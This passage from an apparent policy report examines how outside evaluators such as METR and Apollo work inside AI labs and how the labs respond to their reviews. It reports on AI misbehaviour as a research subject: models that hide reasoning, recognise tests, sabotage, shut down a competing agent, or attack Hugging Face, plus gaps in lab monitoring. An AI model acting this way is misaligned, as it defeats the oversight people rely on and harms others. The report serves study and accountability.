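| Evaluator | Team, length or task | Staff and internal messages | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
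| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Open contact with staff; systems roughly like those of internal risk teams | Yes, with no company veto | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow access, lowest tier | Only with Anthropic's approval | Part of the approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Early stage in October | Less than METR's in October | Less than METR's in October | Details not settled in September |
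| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Pre-approved staff; others only with OpenAI's knowledge; no Slack | Two reports | Confidential material; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Pre-approved researchers; no Slack | Nothing on internal-only models | Confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run | Records of that run; no Slack | Yes, after redaction | Confidential material |
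| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers; no Slack | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential material |

The absence of Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use, matters because an evaluator who reads only finished documents may miss disagreements that those documents don't record.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything that rests on a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence behind the finding, which could leave readers with little besides Apollo's reputation to support a serious claim.

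### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics argued that none of this was what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him and two colleagues. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly back away from.

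Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team met. It could also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. An evaluator working under these terms may struggle to find problems the company would prefer to hide. Mowshowitz said that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomed the choice of groups and thought the investigations worthwhile.

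OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a process for getting statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was granting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The assessors' access to unreleased models, training data and source code does go well beyond what an ordinary customer can examine.

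The industry has no settled rules for evaluators who work inside a lab, but it had earlier work to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes OpenAI, had already described how outside assessments could support a developer's own. It distinguished checks on whether the developer's tests support its conclusions from assessments that apply independent methods. METR had published its proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic had already announced a more generous arrangement. The lack of standards can explain why the two labs' terms differ, but OpenAI did not have to choose the narrower ones.

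### Does safety standing buy access?

METR dealt with both labs that autumn and had much the same standing with safety researchers throughout. Anthropic gave it office space and broad access to internal systems, while OpenAI offered it one training run. METR's reputation may have helped it get invitations from both labs, but cannot explain the difference in their offers, which depended on what each lab was willing to reveal.

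Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the evaluations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work. The two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

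Anthropic said it chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI. Accenture can also supply many more people than a small non-profit. Neither advantage requires a high reputation among safety researchers, so a group can evidently get access without one. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", in a post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, but said the exact details were "still being worked out".

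But METR, not Accenture, got the deepest access first. In October Anthropic placed METR alone in its top tier and said that its other partnerships had more limited access and publication rights. This is some evidence that a reputation in safety matters when a lab decides how much to reveal. Another possible explanation is that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so Anthropic had already seen how it handled confidential material. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing a single chapter, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

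A lab also needs to know that the outsiders it lets in will keep its secrets. METR trains new staff with mock questioning on sensitive subjects and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames. Under its policy, staff should not comment on labs based on non-public information and should avoid blanket statements about them. A lab might prefer a discreet evaluator to a critic who has higher standing among her peers but talks freely about what she sees.

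Personal connections may matter too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, because of its links to people who work for or have invested in Anthropic. METR replied that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, The Straits Times reported. Even if these links did not affect METR's conclusions, they could have made it easier for Anthropic to trust the group. The field is so small that it is hard to tell how much of a lab's trust in a group comes from respect for its work and how much from knowing the people who do it.

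### Conflicts of interest

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" in an open letter published by a group of evaluators. The letter's minimum conditions were that leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept payment or rewards that depend on its findings.

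Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to conflict with the condition on commercial business. Anthropic's direct funding does not by itself breach the condition on payment, which covers only rewards that depend on the findings. But a firm that hopes to keep a valuable client may worry about delivering a harsh report, even if its contract fixes the fee regardless of the result. Anthropic said that in the long term the funding should come from pooled or government sources.

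A related concern applies to Goodfire, whose new role Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz also noted the report that Goodfire had turned the offer down, which suggests that it does not simply do what OpenAI wants. Because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, the arrangement could make models safer while telling the public very little.

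Refusing payment only partly frees an evaluator from depending on the labs. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which labs measure use of their models. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens at public prices, at OpenAI's expense. A non-profit could replace one company's donation with money from another donor, but only OpenAI could give it access to OpenAI's unreleased models and incident records.

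### Does the need for access soften criticism?

The clearest evidence of softening comes from METR itself. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies, which had affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered companies the option of leaving silently and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

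Any careful researcher might drop a claim that is both weakly supported and beside the point. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a lab that knows it will look worse than a competitor has a reason to improve. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite these considerations. METR deserves credit for disclosing them, but readers cannot tell how much the choices changed the report.

There is also good evidence that access does not stop an evaluator from criticizing a lab. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on automated research and development, the use of AI to build better AI, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, given the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the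 questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out a way AI could substantially speed up research.

Five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other evaluator. OpenAI also invited METR back after the Hugging Face report, though on narrower terms than METR had wanted. These cases suggest that serious public criticism doesn't always end a relationship. But METR's main complaint in May was that Anthropic had not shown that its conclusion was justified. An evaluator who said that a lab should withdraw a profitable model would test the relationship much more.

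Older restrictions continued alongside the new rights. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, examined the model's ability to speed up AI research and did not cover alignment. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic could read METR's summary beforehand and make changes, although METR had the final say on the wording. Readers who know only that METR "evaluated" a model therefore don't know which risks it examined or how freely it could write about them.

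This lets a lab use a respected group's reputation to improve its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust among the company's aims in inviting outside experts. That aim is legitimate if the trust comes from what the experts find. But OpenAI could benefit from the reputations of its four embedded assessors as soon as it announced them in November, before any of them had reported. The earlier misunderstanding about METR's work on GPT-4 shows that people can mistake a limited collaboration for an audit even when the lab hasn't made a misleading claim.

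Evaluators can make this harder by publishing the limits of their access along with their findings. METR's right to challenge Anthropic's redactions and Apollo's right to explain OpenAI's help readers judge how much to trust a favourable report, but neither right guarantees another invitation. A lab that dislikes a report can let a four-month pilot end without giving a reason, and outsiders would then find it very hard to tell whether the lab was punishing the evaluator or the project had ended as planned.

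## What labs did with the recommendations of invited reviewers

Labs rarely explain in public how they decide which of their invited reviewers' recommendations to follow, but there are two useful exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI and METR each published an account of what OpenAI did with the advice it received on gpt-oss. METR has since reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models, and has recorded some of the changes Anthropic made in response.

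### The gpt-oss recommendations

Anyone can download gpt-oss and train it further, so an attacker could remove its safeguards or teach it dangerous skills, and OpenAI could not take the model back. Before releasing the larger version, OpenAI's researchers therefore imitated an attacker by training it to comply with unsafe requests and to score as highly as possible on tests of biology and hacking. They then checked whether it reached the "High" level of capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang advised on this method, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

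OpenAI acted on 9 of the 12 recommendations that the reviewers had labelled high urgency but only 2 of the other 10, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR found that OpenAI implemented 5 of METR's 6 urgent recommendations and 3 of its other 11. OpenAI may have trusted the reviewers' judgement of what mattered most. But the reviewers knew about the time limit and may have given priority to things OpenAI could finish in time.

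Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 was already close to the High level and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought that a model's ProtocolQA score could decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. If gpt-oss did badly only because it refused to answer, or because OpenAI had not trained it on similar material, it would look safer than it was.

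OpenAI responded by adding training data made from biology procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. It checked that the model was not refusing to answer. It also added a test built from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories, altered so that a model could not have found them online. Every model OpenAI tried scored below 36.4 per cent on this test, the 80th percentile among 12 experts.

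Other changes made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI reported tasks the model refused separately from tasks it could not do, stated how much skill, data and computing power it assumed an attacker would have, and replaced an outdated virology test with the latest version.

OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- **Several attempts on every test.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model try each task several times and keep the best answer. OpenAI did this for some hacking tests but expected little extra benefit from repeating all the others.
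- **A comparison with closed models.** This would have estimated how much gpt-oss could help where closed models refuse. OpenAI said that its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing, so the comparison would reveal little.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds.** A reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information, and said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

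METR sorted its 17 recommendations into four categories. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities so that tests do not underestimate it.

| Category | Urgent items implemented | All items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None recommended | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

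The urgent item that METR did not count as implemented was a request for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it made its decisions through a "holistic process", based on test results, possible threats, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI had published its research paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore could not check whether OpenAI had kept to them.

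OpenAI listed its clarification of the criteria as an implemented recommendation, but METR considered the request only partly met. This probably explains why OpenAI counted 9 of METR's recommendations as incorporated and METR counted 8. METR had also asked for graphs showing how performance on the biology and hacking tests improved when the model had more computing power or attempts. It classed this request as implemented even though it found such graphs for only one test.

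OpenAI's and METR's figures are inconsistent. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all reviewers, 12 of them urgent, and METR counts 17 of its own, 6 of them urgent. That leaves 5 recommendations for SecureBio and Kang but 6 urgent ones, which cannot both be right. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or classed some differently. Its appendix also describes 10 implemented items, not 11. These discrepancies make it impossible to calculate each reviewer's adoption rate or tell whether OpenAI listened to one more than another.

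The advice could have affected the release indirectly, because a stricter test might have shown that the model reached the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached that level, and OpenAI released it.

### A question about Anthropic's training

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed whether the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They put this risk at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. An internal Anthropic team and METR reviewed the report.

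METR asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that METR's analysis would depend on, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One was that training had not penalised the models for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in their chains of thought. Models penalised for this can learn to hide such thoughts.

Anthropic first replied that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunications that became clear only because of METR's questions, and said that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its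 practices.

This is better evidence of influence than the gpt-oss figures, because Anthropic itself credited METR. But Anthropic said only that METR had sped up the changes, so Anthropic might have made them later anyway. It is also unclear how much METR's reputation contributed. METR's standing may have helped it get access to the confidential material, but after that it needed a precise question and permission to ask for more details. A little-known reviewer with the same opportunity might have found the same mistake.

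METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers independently. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. METR had also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how its models differed in capability. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, adjusted for better training methods, but it kept the estimate confidential. METR thought this was appropriate.

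METR's main objection remained that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning about them, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. The model might also recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. It suggested that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, predict how new models will perform, and try training models on data without discussions of how an AI might scheme.

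### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

For METR's next review, Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR published a review of each version, which makes it possible to compare the report before and after criticism. It recommended that readers refer to its review of the original draft.

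METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* after Anthropic revised the report. One significant issue was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous aims. METR pointed out that such aims could also arise earlier, while a model was learning from large amounts of text or imitating example answers. In the other, METR asked Anthropic to describe more clearly which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, ideally in a form that someone could test. Both issues concerned Anthropic's written argument, not how it trained or guarded the model.

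Other objections became weaker because METR changed its mind. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR first thought that the report gave significantly too little information about this scan. Anthropic then privately shared more results and explained that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people had carried out a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to a minor one. A fall in the number of issues therefore shows that the two sides came closer to agreement, but this was partly because METR changed its position based on evidence that the public could not see.

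METR's two main objections remained after the revision. It suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them might mean little. It also thought that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether better supporting software could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three employees initially said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed it. METR worried that the five might have felt pressure to change their answers.

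In 2025, Anthropic had said that its conclusions depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The new report also left out this condition. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but the 3 March version still did not include it.

METR also recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests that staff would never use to improve a model, because a model can do well on familiar tests without becoming better behaved in general. It suggested using several different AI models to check training tasks, so that others might catch what one missed. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee separately found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood later found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

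The public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks when METR finished its review. METR said those weeks, which passed without major incidents, made it more confident that the risk was very low. The review came too late to delay the release, although Anthropic could still have restricted the model or applied the advice to its successors.

### Corrections to a survey

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its broader risk report of February 2026, where it argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR criticised this argument in May but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It then told METR that one of the five people it had followed up with had never directly answered the question.

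METR treated this as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements the survey asked about. METR removed both issues from the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in anticipation of these changes, so the removals don't confirm that Anthropic made them.

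Four significant issues and three minor ones remained, most of them about the survey. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it close to zero. The survey also asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low estimates. METR recommended more neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1 per cent.

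Anthropic could correct its description of the results by editing a sentence, but it would have needed a new survey to meet the other objections. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. The review's conclusions did not apply to Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to models' behaviour in tests, such as Claude Mythos 5 shutting down a competing AI agent in a workspace shared by several agents. METR had warned in March that Anthropic might be missing some misbehaviour, but the new test results are enough on their own to explain the higher rating.

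A disagreement over automated research was harder to settle. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, a model meets it if capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached this point. It let METR examine the claim over 11 weeks, with access to internal test scores, data on training and interviews with researchers, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

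METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

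Anthropic did not block this conclusion, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to its policy.

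That same week, in a filing ahead of its planned public share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic's position had shifted somewhat since August, and METR's investigation may have contributed. But Anthropic also had newer models by then, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors.

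Correcting the description of a survey creates no obligation to improve security or monitoring, but admitting that a model has crossed the threshold could be expensive. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken serious steps by that point to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

### Methods, thresholds and releases

In these cases the labs changed their test methods and the wording of their reports more readily than their thresholds, and no lab is known to have changed a release decision because of the reviews. This difference is partly due to what the labs asked the reviewers to do. OpenAI asked for advice on testing, and Anthropic released the Opus models before METR finished reviewing its reports on them. METR also agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what either lab would do if a respected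 reviewer concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release.

There is better evidence that OpenAI resisted publishing its thresholds, because METR asked for its criteria twice. OpenAI said it already had some, so publishing them would have taken little work, and the 14-day limit does not explain why it kept them private. It may have had security reasons. But published criteria also let outsiders argue that a company has crossed its own threshold, as METR and Cotra did with Anthropic.

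These cases cannot show how much the reviewers' reputations mattered, because METR, SecureBio and Kang were all well regarded, and neither lab is known to have put similar recommendations from little-known reviewers through the same process. The labs also had some control over what the public learned. OpenAI could have vetoed METR's account of the gpt-oss review. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of the two reports from February 2026, but it let METR publish serious criticism.

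METR had more success correcting facts than disputing judgements. Anthropic revised its account of the chain of thought after looking into its own training, and it could confirm from its records that an employee had not answered a question. It could not so easily check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests, or how much a survey of 16 people could establish, and the two sides still disagreed on those questions despite METR's standing.

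## How lab staff carry outside opinion into the company

An outsider can also influence a lab uninvited, by persuading its staff. Technical staff read researchers they respect and sometimes talk to them. When an argument convinces some of them, they push for a change inside the company, and managers have to consider whether refusing would drive away people who are hard to replace. The outsider's reputation matters most at the start, because lab staff are among the people whose opinions form it. Once staff are pushing for the change, their bargaining power matters more.

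### Why managers might give way

In early 2025, Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argued that employees have more power over the technology than chief executives do. An AI technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author accepted that the number had since grown but thought very few people could improve on the best models. Standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year, and a lab that lost them could not train replacements quickly. The author also thought employees were more open to criticism than executives, because they hear more of it and have less pride at stake in changing their minds.

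The same commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because executives control the budgets. Some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and others with similar ideas will take their place. Staff would have to organise to use their power fully.

AI researchers move easily between companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, a startup that had raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and that some were going to OpenAI. A month later, CNN (2026) reported that an unusually large number of people had left xAI in a short time. But a lab that attracts researchers from other companies can also lose a few of its own without much harm.

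Staff pressure does not always help safety. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Altman returned, and three directors who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. Several of OpenAI's safety researchers appear not to have signed. The episode shows that staff can defeat a board when nearly all of them agree, but a respected safety critic rarely has that much support inside a lab.

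Safety staff are also a small minority. For Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the research firm Glass.ai searched public sources and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3 per cent of the four labs' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own.

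Eight people known for their concern about safety left OpenAI in the first months of 2024. One was Jan Leike, who had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. He complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups. The departures evidently did not force OpenAI to meet Leike's demands, and they left fewer people inside the company who might take up an outsider's warning.

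A resignation may have had more effect in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after reading METR's report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He later described the report as a shock, and it helped persuade him to leave. The public warning he gave when he resigned spread widely, and his departure put pressure on Anthropic. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei then endorsed slowing the development of the most advanced models. However, the attack had already alarmed lawmakers and the public, and both executives might have spoken without Coxon.

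Recruitment should give labs another reason to care what safety researchers think of them, because labs hire from the same small field. Unhappy employees can also join a competitor or start one, as Amodei and others did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. But labs rarely cite hiring or retention when they explain a safety decision, so the evidence that these concerns change their decisions is mostly indirect.

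### What insiders and outsiders tell each other

Some outsiders, such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, talk to lab staff constantly. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders, he writes that researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but that others occasionally tell him things that seem to be important trade secrets. He also hears a good deal about one company from friends at another.

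Shlegeris estimates that a job at a lab would improve his knowledge about as much as knowing today what he would otherwise know in 2.5 months. Lab staff he asked gave similar answers, though he is unsure of the figure and would like someone to survey them properly. The most important things he misses by not working at a lab are how labs train current models to behave well, what goes wrong and how the labs fix it. He also finds it hard to judge from outside how people at a lab respond to evidence that a model has bad aims, or whether they would make good decisions under pressure.

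Conversations with lab staff probably improve an outsider's advice as well as making the lab more receptive to it. A researcher who knows roughly what a lab is doing can avoid recommending something it has already tried. Employees choose whom to talk to, so a researcher with a good reputation may get better information, give better advice, and earn a still better reputation.

Shlegeris expects lab staff's advantage in information to shrink in the short term, because competition pushes labs to release models quickly. The advantage could become much larger later if AI dramatically speeds up AI research. A lab that got far ahead this way would have less reason to release its best models, and gossip might dwindle when outside advice mattered most.

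### How a draft reached OpenAI's leaders

In the summer of 2026, some lab employees were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps, which might make models more capable but harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to it in an internal Slack channel. The channel had about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

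By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

Balesni already held the view that Greenblatt was urging on OpenAI. He and another OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability before either of them joined the company. By hiring them, OpenAI had brought in two well-known advocates of that view. Greenblatt's draft may have given them a concrete proposal to work from, but they would probably have raised the issue anyway.

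OpenAI's leaders endorsed the argument to some extent. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", although he too was worried about starting a race to build models that people could not monitor. In October the company agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable would require a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It is not known to have adopted the proposal.

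### Ten worried employees

Shlegeris has argued that a few committed employees could get safety measures adopted even at a company with little interest in them. He imagines ten employees deeply worried about misaligned models at a developer in a great hurry. At many startups, whoever does a piece of work largely decides how to do it, so the ten could introduce measures that require little work from their colleagues, such as monitoring how the company uses its own models. Since they would have little political influence, they would have to make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

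They would also need computing power. Ten people in a company with about 1,000 researchers might expect 1 per cent of it. Shlegeris suggested 3 per cent, after a colleague argued that some of the group's projects would be easy to justify on other grounds.

Critics replied that he greatly overestimated what such a group could do. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, and that the group would probably get closer to 0.3 per cent of the computing power. This critic accepted that monitoring internal use after the fact might be an exception, because it would disrupt only a few people's work. Supporters of the argument conceded that some of the ten would need political skills that few safety researchers have.

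Events at OpenAI give the critics some support. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. A company can fail to adopt even a modest-sounding measure if it threatens a release date. Constantin (2026) reports the warning and the reply in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, based on a letter from 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who cited The New York Times. After the attack, OpenAI introduced a new system to catch misbehaving agents faster.

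### The exit agreements of 2024

Lab staff and former staff had more success in 2024 with a complaint about their own contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that April and gave up equity so he could criticise the company. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*.

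In mid-May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned, and people began to ask why so few former employees explained their departures. The journalist Kelsey Piper then reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit terms banned former employees from criticizing the company and allowed it to cancel their vested equity. Sam Altman acknowledged the equity clause and said OpenAI was already changing it. Within about a week, the company told former employees they would keep their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

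In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees published an open letter. It asked AI companies to stop using such agreements, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not retaliate against those who went public after internal channels had failed, according to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. Several current OpenAI employees withheld their names because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in a New York Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

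Press coverage probably determined when OpenAI acted. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had produced no known change in the preceding weeks, whereas Altman responded about a day after Piper's article appeared. But Piper needed former employees to tell her about the terms. Her article also gave current employees a reason to be angry, because OpenAI might one day have used the same clause against them. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI was trying to calm its staff and how much it was trying to end the bad publicity. The change cost OpenAI little money, since Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

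Anthropic's case got much less press coverage. At the end of June, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong, a forum he runs that many AI safety researchers read, that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign secret agreements not to disparage the company. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there within days. He said Anthropic had included such terms in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

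McCandlish also said that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. If so, the company started a month before Habryka's post, probably because of the scandal at OpenAI. Habryka's post seems to have led to a public explanation and a promise to people who had already signed. A founder's quick reply on a specialist forum suggests that Anthropic cared what its readers thought. Those readers included Anthropic's own staff, potential hires and researchers whose good opinion it valued, so the reply does not show which group mattered most.

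### What staff may publish

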